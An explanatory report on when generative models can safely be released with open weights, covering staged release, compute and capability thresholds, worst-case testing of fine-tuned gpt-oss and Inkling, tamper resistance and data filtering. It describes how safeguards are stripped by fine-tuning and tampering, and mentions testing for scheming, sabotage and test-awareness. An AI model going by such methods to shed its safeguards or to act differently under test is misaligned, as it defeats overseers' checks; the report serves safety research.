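# When is a generative model safe to release with open weights? The search for a release threshold

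## What an open release is and what a threshold would have to decide

A generative AI model produces text, images, audio or video. Its weights are numbers, often billions of them, that are adjusted during training and determine what the model can do. Anyone with the weights, code to run them and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, run and modify. A release threshold is a rule for deciding which models a developer may publish this way. Developers and researchers have argued over that rule since at least 2019, when the AI company OpenAI held back a text model called GPT-2, and they still haven't settled it.

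"Open-weight" is a more exact term for these models than "open source", which people often use, because most of the releases leave out the training data and training code (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). The usual alternative to an open release is a hosted service, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests through a website or an API, which lets other software use the model.

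Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model without permission. Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, and it can add abilities or remove refusals. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that in most cases it takes around 1% of the computation used in the main training run.

### What the developer gives up

The developer of a hosted model can withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published later in 2025 and that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing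 platform Hugging Face. If evaluators had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but nobody would have had to install it.

A developer that has published its weights also can't monitor how people use them, whereas the operator of a hosted service can check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Anyone running a private copy can also switch off filters, at least the kind that run as separate software and screen a model's inputs and outputs.

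That leaves the safeguards trained into the weights, such as refusing dangerous requests, and fine-tuning can remove those. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the process laborious. Once one skilled team has removed a model's safeguards and published the result, people without that skill can download and run it, as Tse and colleagues observe.

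The contrast with hosted services is less sharp than this suggests. Users also trick hosted models into harmful answers with carefully worded requests, and customers have overridden safeguards through the fine-tuning options that some companies sell. A downloaded model, meanwhile, is of little use without the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability from real access to it, and estimates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight high-end processors, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. But an outsider can rent processors, and many models are small. The paper also notes that a reduced version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 runs on a personal computer. Hardware costs are a real obstacle to running the largest models, but they are a poor basis for a safety rule.

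A developer who withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but a mistaken release can't be undone. Waiting loses whatever good the model would have done in the meantime, which may be a lot, since outside researchers can study open weights in ways no hosted service permits.

### A scale of access

Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and offering it for public download. Irene Solaiman, who led the GPT-2 release at OpenAI before moving to Hugging Face, set out the standard classification of release methods in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper sorts the generative systems of 2018 to 2022 into six levels according to how their developers first released them.

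| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and they may not know that the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Use the system in steps, with time between the steps for research on its risks | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type requests into an interface on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Send requests from their own software, and sometimes fine-tune, within the developer's limits | GPT-3 |
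| Downloadable | Run and modify the weights, without some other component such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Obtain everything, including data and code | BigScience's BLOOM |

Open weights begin at the downloadable level. A developer can still try to restrict downloads to approved people, but Solaiman thought this was an unreliable technical barrier because researchers share files with colleagues.

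The scale lists the options but gives no way to choose among them. Solaiman wrote that no standards body existed to define responsible release and that there was "no clear standard for when a system is safe for broad public release". More than three years later, Tse and colleagues reported that nobody had set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Companies have adopted release policies in the meantime, so the complaint may no longer fully hold, but two early cases show what the people making these decisions were missing.

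### GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model predicted the next word of a text and wrote startlingly coherent paragraphs for the time. OpenAI had built it in four sizes, which it published in stages: 124 million parameters, or weights, in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) says the company delayed the larger models because it feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, and wanted time to study each size before publishing the next.

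During those nine months OpenAI gave four research institutions early access and watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse but almost nobody attempting it. That finding, the useful applications that had appeared, and advice from partners made the company confident enough to publish the larger models. None of these reasons was a numerical threshold set in advance. OpenAI also acknowledged that monitoring public discussion could miss governments and serious criminal groups, which would be unlikely to announce their plans there.

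The larger problem was deciding whether GPT-2 was special at all. Shevlane calls this the identification problem in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers. To justify withholding a model, a developer has to identify an ability that is both risky and not yet widely available, which is hard because AI research mostly advances in small steps. One critic mocked OpenAI for treating GPT-2 as dangerous when it had beaten the previous record on a standard test of text prediction by 0.8 points. Withholding a model also works only while other developers do the same. Before the end of the year, a group at Brown University had published a similar model, partly to prove that it could.

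The release of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into images, went wrong faster. Its developer, the London company Stability AI, also planned a staged release. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* offered the weights to approved researchers and reported that more than 10,000 testers were already making 1.7 million images a day on a hosted version. The weights then leaked, 12 days after the first hosted release by Solaiman's count. That count is uncertain because the news site ActuIA dates the release to researchers to 10 August 2022 and the public release to 22 August, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the leak to 17 August. The 12 days fit only if they run from the earlier hosted test. Either way, the leak came before the public release, and users of the forum 4chan were soon making sexual images of celebrities with the model.

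Stability AI went ahead with the public release. The package included a filter for unwanted images, and the company wrote in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that users could readily adjust its settings. The licence made users responsible for using the model lawfully and ethically.

### The four parts of a threshold

A release threshold needs a quantity to measure, a cutoff, a rule for handling uncertainty, and someone with the authority to decide. In 2019, OpenAI used the number of parameters as a rough measure and handled uncertainty by waiting, but it had no cutoff that anyone else could have applied. At Stability AI, whoever leaked the weights made the release decision instead of the company.

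*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three quantities on which a threshold could be set. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Capability is what the model can do in tests, such as help with a cyberattack. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm. The closer a quantity is to harm, the harder it is to measure. Anyone with the training records can calculate compute, whereas the paper calls existing estimates of AI risk highly unreliable.

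Older industries can set very precise risk thresholds. US aviation regulators say that a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An equivalent for AI might be that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Nobody can yet estimate such a number well, so Koessler and colleagues advise companies to decide how much risk they would accept, work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and then test for those capabilities. Capability thresholds are now the most common kind in frontier AI, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk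 Management* (2026). A developer that sets a threshold after testing can always place it just above the result, and the paper also stresses that developers should fix their criteria before the assessment begins.

Uncertainty weighs more heavily on an open release, and a little notation shows why. Let C be the dangerous ability that a developer measures, L the line, and u a margin for error. A hosted model passes if

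C + u < L

where C describes the service as the developer runs it, filters included. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues argue, the developer has to assess what a well-resourced outsider could extract from the weights by modifying them. Call that C*. It cannot be lower than C, because the outsider is free to leave the model alone. The margin grows too, since no developer can try every modification in advance and no later patch will reach every copy. The same model can therefore pass as a hosted service and fail as a download. How wide to make u is a matter of judgement. A margin that covered every conceivable modification would block almost any capable model, and a margin of zero would assume that the developer's own tests had found everything.

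In practice, developers have mostly decided when a model is safe to release. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate judges of how much risk society should accept, because the risk falls on the public. But a national regulator governs only one country, and people anywhere can download the weights. For that reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

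### Five tests of a good threshold

What would make one threshold better than another? Heim and Koessler list the qualities that a regulator should want in a measure: it should track risk, be cheap to calculate, resist evasion, be available before deployment and allow outsiders to check it. They had AI regulation in general in mind. Open weights call for a somewhat different list:

1. A developer can apply the threshold before release.
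2. It predicts harm.
3. It covers modified copies of the model.
4. It stays meaningful as models improve.
5. It works across modalities, that is, for text, images, audio and video alike.

Training compute is a useful test case because legislators have already used it to set thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. A developer can easily check a model against this threshold before release, and can estimate the number of operations before training starts.

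Compute is less reliable for predicting harm. More compute generally means more ability, but a model does not always need much ability to do harm. Solaiman gave Hendrix (2023) an example in *Responsible Release and Accountability for Generative AI Systems*. Someone fine-tuned an open model on one of the vilest boards on 4chan and published it as GPT-4chan. The model was weak but produced abuse, and Hugging Face took it down for its content. Neither a compute threshold nor a capability threshold would have caught it. "We don't necessarily have good thresholds for that," Solaiman said.

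Modified copies are a worse problem for a compute threshold, because a model's abilities can change a great deal while its compute figure barely changes. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as multiplying the original compute by five to twenty. The fine-tuning involved adds perhaps 1% to the compute count.

Compute thresholds also become outdated as training methods grow more efficient. The same number of operations then produces a more capable model, so a limit that once marked the most advanced systems no longer does. Capability thresholds become outdated for a different reason. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year, so an ability found only in closed models when a developer sets its threshold may soon appear in a model anyone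 can download for free.

A compute threshold works poorly across modalities, as Stable Diffusion shows. Stability AI trained the model for about a month on a cluster of 4,000 Nvidia A100 processors. One A100 at full rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so the cluster could have performed at most around 3 × 10²⁴ in a month. That is roughly a third of the European threshold, yet people began misusing the model before its official release. However, the European threshold is meant for general-purpose models, and Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as a first filter to select models for closer examination. They expect other laws to deal with dangerous models that fall below a compute threshold.

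Measuring ability directly would not solve this either, because scores for writing code and rendering a face have no common unit. Solaiman had no standard way to compare what the text, image, audio and video systems in her 2023 timeline could do, so she placed them all at the same height.

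## Testing what a model can do after its safeguards are removed

In most safety tests of language models, a developer sends requests and grades the answers, for example by counting how often the model refuses to help with crimes or weapons. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these tests cover only the released version of an open-weight model, which an attacker can change. The released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0% on a set of long written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and the copy beat human experts' approximate score of 20%.

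Even for a model that nobody modifies, this kind of testing gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, because somebody else may write a prompt that gets a harmful answer where the testers got only refusals. Che, Casper and colleagues make this point about language models in general in *Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities*, and add that such tests can't fully assess the risks of open weights.

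In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured how much removing a model's safeguards increases the dangerous ability it shows in chemistry, biology and hacking. They tested two families of open-weight models, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the increase was greater in larger models. So refusal rates are an even worse guide to a model's abilities without safeguards when the model is large.

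A worst-case test deals with this by having the developer modify the model as a malicious user might before measuring its dangerous abilities. In the notation of the previous section, an ordinary test measures C, the ability of the model as shipped, while a worst-case test tries to estimate C*, the most ability a well-resourced outsider could get out of the weights.

The developer must at least remove the model's refusals. It can also train the model on the dangerous subject, connect it to tools such as a web browser, and allow it many attempts at each task. Developers mostly test the model on harmless tasks, such as finding the mistake in an ordinary laboratory protocol, in place of the steps that make an attack difficult. They can then compare its score with the score of human experts, a threshold fixed in advance, or the scores of models that people can already use.

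### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had planned a mid-July 2025 release for its first open-weight language model in years. Days beforehand, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release indefinitely so that staff could run more safety tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark on why the company set a high bar for the release: "This one can't be deprecated." Phillips's *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek* reports that this was the second delay in two months. OpenAI published the weights in August, along with the study by Wallace and colleagues.

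In the study, OpenAI measured the model against its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets a level called High for each. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI ran worst-case tests only in biology and cybersecurity because it judged that the model was far from High in self-improvement and that a little extra training was unlikely to get it there.

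The researchers assumed a strong attacker with expertise in machine learning, good infrastructure, the means to gather specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The only limit they assumed was that this attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate the attacker, they used OpenAI's best methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for its successes. In one round of training, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general science questions.

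**Biology.** The researchers trained the model to search the web while reasoning, and gave it biology questions from public and in-house collections. In early experiments, it was furthest behind human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, so they added exercises for that skill. They then ran four main tests. The table draws on the study and on OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical description the company published with the weights.

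| Test | Task | Expert score used for comparison | Result for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that is hard to find in print | 80%, the experts' most common answers taken together | Below, though above the 63% of a strong individual expert |
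| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published laboratory protocol | 54% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the mistake in an unpublished protocol from an expert's own work | 36.4% | Below |

The fine-tuned model had a lot of knowledge but was worse than good scientists at working out why an experiment had failed. It also scored lower than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High, on every test except Tacit Knowledge, where it scored one point higher. The model card, which reports results for the final version of gpt-oss rather than a near-final one, shows o3 ahead on that test too, so the one-point lead means little.

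SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open-weight rival when the testing began. Two more Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while OpenAI was still working. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was still the best open model in most of OpenAI's comparisons, usually by a small margin, but on TroubleshootingBench it had a clear lead over all three.

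OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, so the comparison erred toward caution, overstating the danger its release would add. The unequal treatment doesn't affect whether the fine-tuned model was dangerous in absolute terms.

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. They gave it a command line, standard security tools and a web browser that blocked pages with solutions. For the final test, they used professional-level challenges held out of training and five simulated computer networks, in which the model had to carry out a whole attack.

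The training barely helped. On the professional challenges, the fine-tuned model came within 3 points of o3, but its improvement over the original gpt-oss was too small to distinguish from chance. In the simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser was also little use, since the model made no attempt to search in 74% of cases and searching helped it make progress in 4%. Most failures came from poor general competence, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

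The researchers also tried other ways of raising the score, including imitation of a stronger model's successful solutions, and none added more than 4 points. More attempts did help. To estimate how many an attacker would need, they fitted this curve to the results:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here pass@k is the share of challenges that the model solves at least once in k attempts, p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat the same failure. If attempts were independent, α would equal 1. The fitted curve reached 75% on the professional challenges at 367 attempts. Wallace and colleagues thought that a well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts when privately searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

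OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field. According to the study, the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, without significantly advancing it, and this finding contributed to the decision to publish. In the conference version of the paper, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) described the net new harm as "limited".

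It is unclear how far to rely on this evaluation, because OpenAI chose the attacker, the tests and the threshold. OpenAI did invite criticism before the release, and it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations made by three outside reviewers. One reviewer, the evaluation organisation METR, made 17 of the 22 and later published an account of the process. METR (2025) discloses that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI had to approve the text and asked for the removal of one reference to an unpublished draft. Reviewers could recommend only what OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days.

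METR considered six of its recommendations urgent and judged that OpenAI had fully dealt with five. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it made these decisions through a holistic process, and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share those thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

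The verdict on gpt-oss may have depended largely on one test, the 108-question ProtocolQA. METR noted that it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 hadn't already beaten the expert score. A reviewer recommended dropping it from the criteria because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it revealed a weakness that the other tests missed, which seems like the right decision, and added TroubleshootingBench as a second check. But outsiders can't tell how close gpt-oss came to the threshold, or whether OpenAI moved the threshold after testing started.

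### Inkling and the shortage of comparable tests

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model other than OpenAI's whose developer had reported testing a maliciously fine-tuned version before release. In July, the American company Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, after similar tests, which it describes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*.

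The company's own tests had three parts. The first covered weapons and hacking, and measured both the models' knowledge and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. The second covered direct requests for harmful content and misuse of the models as agents that operate software tools. The third paired harmful requests with innocent ones that looked similar, in 17 languages, using text, images and audio, so a model that refused everything suspicious would do badly on the innocent requests. In all three parts, the results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

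Four outside organisations also had early access:

- Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules on model behaviour.
- Handshake AI tested how the models treated vulnerable users, in conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and also tested child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
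- Apollo Research looked for behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control, such as scheming, sabotage, and recognising when a test is under way.

According to Thinking Machines, the testers found that in some areas Inkling's abilities would not meaningfully add to what people could already do with open models. In others, where safeguards were the issue, they found that Inkling's safeguards were not meaningfully weaker than its rivals'. The second finding is not very reassuring for an open-weight model, since users can remove the safeguards from all of these models.

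The company therefore fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. These versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open models. Thinking Machines concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

As described, this was a milder test than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines trained its variants to comply, while OpenAI also trained its copies to be better at biology and hacking. The difference may not be large in practice. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of their biology model's improvement to the removal of refusals and to the web browser, and specialised training hardly improved their hacking model. But they tested only one model, in 2025, and another might benefit more from the extra training. Thinking Machines also reported its conclusions without scores, so readers can't see how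 wide the margins were. The company wrote that neither of its models was among the most capable and that its approach would have to change as its models approached the frontier.

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (RAND, May 2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that developers mostly evaluate open-weight models with methods that were designed for closed models and miss the risks particular to open weights. They propose four criteria for what they call proportional evaluation, and they systematically reviewed how developers had evaluated the open-weight models released from January 2025 to April 2026. Only one of the 37 model families met all four criteria, and most met none.

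The count in that review shows that most developers are far from being able to apply a threshold based on C*, because they have not started estimating it. A low mark does not mean that a model is dangerous, since a weak model may be harmless however badly its developer tested it. Inkling came out after the period the review covers.

### Could lasting safeguards move the line?

Everything so far assumes that attackers can remove a model's safeguards. If a developer could build in safeguards that survived fine-tuning, C* would fall, and a more capable model could pass the same threshold. Tamper resistance is the effort needed to undo a safeguard by modifying the weights. Researchers often express it as the number of fine-tuning steps that a model withstands. Each step adjusts the weights slightly after the model has processed a batch of examples.

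One approach is to add safeguards after the main training. Developers can train a model to refuse, try to make it unlearn a subject, or train it against simulated tampering so that it resists real tampering. The inventors of these defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that the best defences withstand several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers attack them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

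O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Ignorance* that training safeguards into a finished model probably leaves its knowledge in place and changes only how readily the model reveals it, so a little more training can make that knowledge accessible again. When they fine-tuned protected models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the protection soon stopped working. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could therefore disable the safeguards without knowing it.

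The alternative is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the text on which a model trains. *Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough public experiment of this kind. The researchers, mostly from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed in whether, and how strictly, the researchers had filtered the text.

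The researchers compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. More than 91% of documents passed this first check. The stricter of two filters discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the total in the main phase of training. The gentler filter did the same in the main phase, but in a shorter final phase it sent flagged documents to a small language model that separated the worrying ones from ordinary biology. This roughly halved the share of documents lost in that phase, from 9.4% to 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

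Measuring what the models did not know proved harder than expected. The researchers used a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores for general knowledge, reading or common sense.

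The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models regained much less than the others, and resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after training. Only one kind of attack, which interfered with the model's internal signals as it ran, worked better against the filtered models than against those defences. It worked on the multiple-choice version of the test but not on the other, so it may have improved the model's guessing more than its knowledge of biology.

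O'Brien and colleagues don't consider an attack of ten thousand steps large. It took about 17 hours on two processors and used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the number in the original training. Anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand for little extra money. The researchers have more hope that the cost of good training material will deter attackers. The dataset and test they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Casper and colleagues are less confident, noting that tampering may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody has established how much of an obstacle the data is. The need for such data would presumably stop a lone novice, but it would not stop the attacker in OpenAI's study, who can collect specialist data and has millions to spend on computing alone.

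A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can supply it with text in the same way by connecting it to a search engine.

The researchers reply that if the information is that easy to find, a person could look it up without the model. This is only partly convincing, because finding the right paper takes skill. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. The same may be true of models, though the team knew of no direct test on large ones. If it is, filtering would still make a model less useful to a novice.

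Circuit breaking, an additional defence that scrambles a model's internal processing when a harmful subject comes up, did stop the models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Mixing false statements about biological threats into the training data brought no clear benefit and often improved the models' scores on the test, perhaps because even false biology made them more familiar with the vocabulary.

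OpenAI got a weaker result from filtering. It had removed some hazardous text from the training data of gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and did the same to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have fallen behind o4-mini in biology, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict.

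OpenAI's result doesn't refute *Deep Ignorance*. Halving a dataset is a much weaker filter than discarding every document that mentions two suspicious terms, and a fact that appears in many documents will probably survive it. OpenAI also compared two different models, which could differ in other ways, while *Deep Ignorance* compared models that differed only in the filtering. But its models were small and weak by the standards of the time, and it tested them only with questions about facts. Neither study is therefore a controlled test of filtering on a model capable enough to cause concern. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter a great deal, but developers seldom publish them.

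Filtering probably can't help with every kind of harm either. Teams that filtered out abusive and toxic text sometimes ended up with models that were easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can find, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive. Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. A very capable model might also infer what the filter had removed. Thinking Machines gives this as a reason for regarding filtering as a research question and not yet a solution.

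For now, filtering can make some kinds of scientific knowledge harder to recover from a model, which is a reason to do it. It would justify a more permissive threshold only if the developer had tested the model in question with web access and shown that C* had fallen.

### What a passed test proves

Suppose that T is the highest score that a developer manages to get out of a modified model. T must lie somewhere between the ability of the model as shipped and the most that any outsider could extract:

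C ≤ T ≤ C*

If T is above the line L, so is C*, and the model has failed, but C* may be above L even when T is below it. A failed worst-case test is therefore much stronger evidence than a passed one, provided the test measures the right thing. Nobody can observe the distance between T and C*, but the margin for error, u, has to cover it.

OpenAI's study gives some idea of that gap. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and included no real undiscovered software flaws. They also used basic tools, although earlier research had shown that results can improve with software that keeps track of a long task and divides it among several copies of a model. An attacker might also add the filtered documents back to the training data. However, few outsiders in 2025 could have matched OpenAI's training methods, and the extra techniques they tried made little difference.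 The test was therefore probably a fair approximation of what attackers could do that year.

However, METR noted that OpenAI had not asked it to consider actors with more resources than the study assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own legitimate purposes and then publishes the new weights, without anyone intending harm.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) raises a general objection to release tests. A developer tests one model, but people go on to use models derived from it, which nobody is required to test. Public repositories hold millions of models, many of which are modified, merged or compressed versions of a much smaller number of originals. With each generation of changes, the models people run differ more from the one the developer tested.

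A worst-case test partly answers this objection, because testers try to anticipate the most dangerous modified version of the model. But they have mostly studied fine-tuning, and Casper and colleagues list several other ways to weaken a model's safeguards, including merging it with another model and compressing it. There is no standard set of attacks. Results also change with an attack's settings, and researchers differ in whether they count steps, tokens, computation or effort. Two developers who each report that a model passed a tampering test could therefore mean quite different things.

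The uncertainty also grows over time, because the weights stay the same while the means of exploiting them improve. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models were still well below expert hackers. By April 2026, as Thinking Machines recounts, Anthropic was reporting that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and had written working attacks without human guidance. Mythos Preview is a different and stronger model than gpt-oss, so this does not show that OpenAI misjudged gpt-oss, but strong models can help to train weaker ones. OpenAI used o3 to write some of the biology exercises for its test, and an attacker today could use a much better model. Such training does not always help. When the researchers trained gpt-oss to imitate a stronger model's hacking solutions, its scores did not improve.

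Passing such a test therefore supports a claim limited to a particular date and budget. For gpt-oss, the claim is that in mid-2025 a team with OpenAI's methods and a few million dollars' worth of computing could not raise the model's capabilities to a threshold that OpenAI has not published. A developer could make such a claim more useful by stating the threshold and how far below it the model scored, and by repeating the test as methods improve. If the model later failed, the developer could at least warn the people who have to defend against its misuse.

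Wallace and colleagues did not expect the good results to last. They wrote that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. Models would then start to fail worst-case tests, and developers would have to keep their weights private or find safeguards that withstand tampering better than any now available.

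## Comparing a release with what is already available

A worst-case test measures how much a modified model could help an attacker, but the attacker may already have the same help from another source. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. OpenAI and Thinking Machines relied on this comparison when they published gpt-oss and Inkling. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had already described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to judge the risks of openness.

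For any one kind of harm, the idea is a subtraction:

marginal risk = R(with the release) − R(without it)

where R is the risk to society. The answer can be negative, if a release helps defenders more than attackers. Nobody can observe both worlds, so an analyst needs a stand-in for the world without the release. This stand-in is the baseline, and people who disagree about open weights often have different baselines in mind.

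### A framework in six steps

In early 2024, 25 researchers from universities, companies and civil society set out how to make the comparison. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, borrowed from threat modelling, a practice in computer security in which analysts work out who might attack a system and how. Their framework covers deliberate misuse and has six steps:

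1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given steps 2 and 3.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

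Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to the use of AI to find flaws in software. The threat comes from individual hackers, small groups and states, all of whom already had plenty of help without open models. Fuzzing tools, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, are much older than chatbots, and so is Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing a system's security by attacking it. Attackers also have a natural advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Companies defend themselves by layering their security so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, searching their own software with the same tools, and paying outsiders to report the flaws they find.

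For the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had used open models to automate the search for software flaws. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this, but it was unclear whether the tools ran on open models. Closed models weren't obviously safer, since ChatGPT and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 both spotted the problem when the researchers gave them the same piece of faulty code. A company that hosts a model can watch for such requests, but honest programmers make them too, so the company can't easily tell which ones are misuse.

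Defenders seemed able to counter the added risk, since they could use the same models and had better access to their own systems. The researchers concluded that the marginal risk was low. Under the sixth step, they listed the assumptions behind this conclusion: that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not shift the balance dramatically towards attackers.

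Those assumptions look weaker now. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, reports that an open-weight Chinese model called GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. This was a researchers' demonstration, so it doesn't show that criminals are doing the same, and writing an attack from a published fix is a different task from finding an unknown flaw. But the model worked from the defenders' own repairs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that better models mainly help defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found little concrete evidence on how well society's defences work against AI misuse, so the fifth step often relies on guesswork.

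The framework can also weigh against release. Kapoor and colleagues' other example was digitally altered intimate images made without the subject's consent, for which they found a considerable marginal risk and no easy defence.

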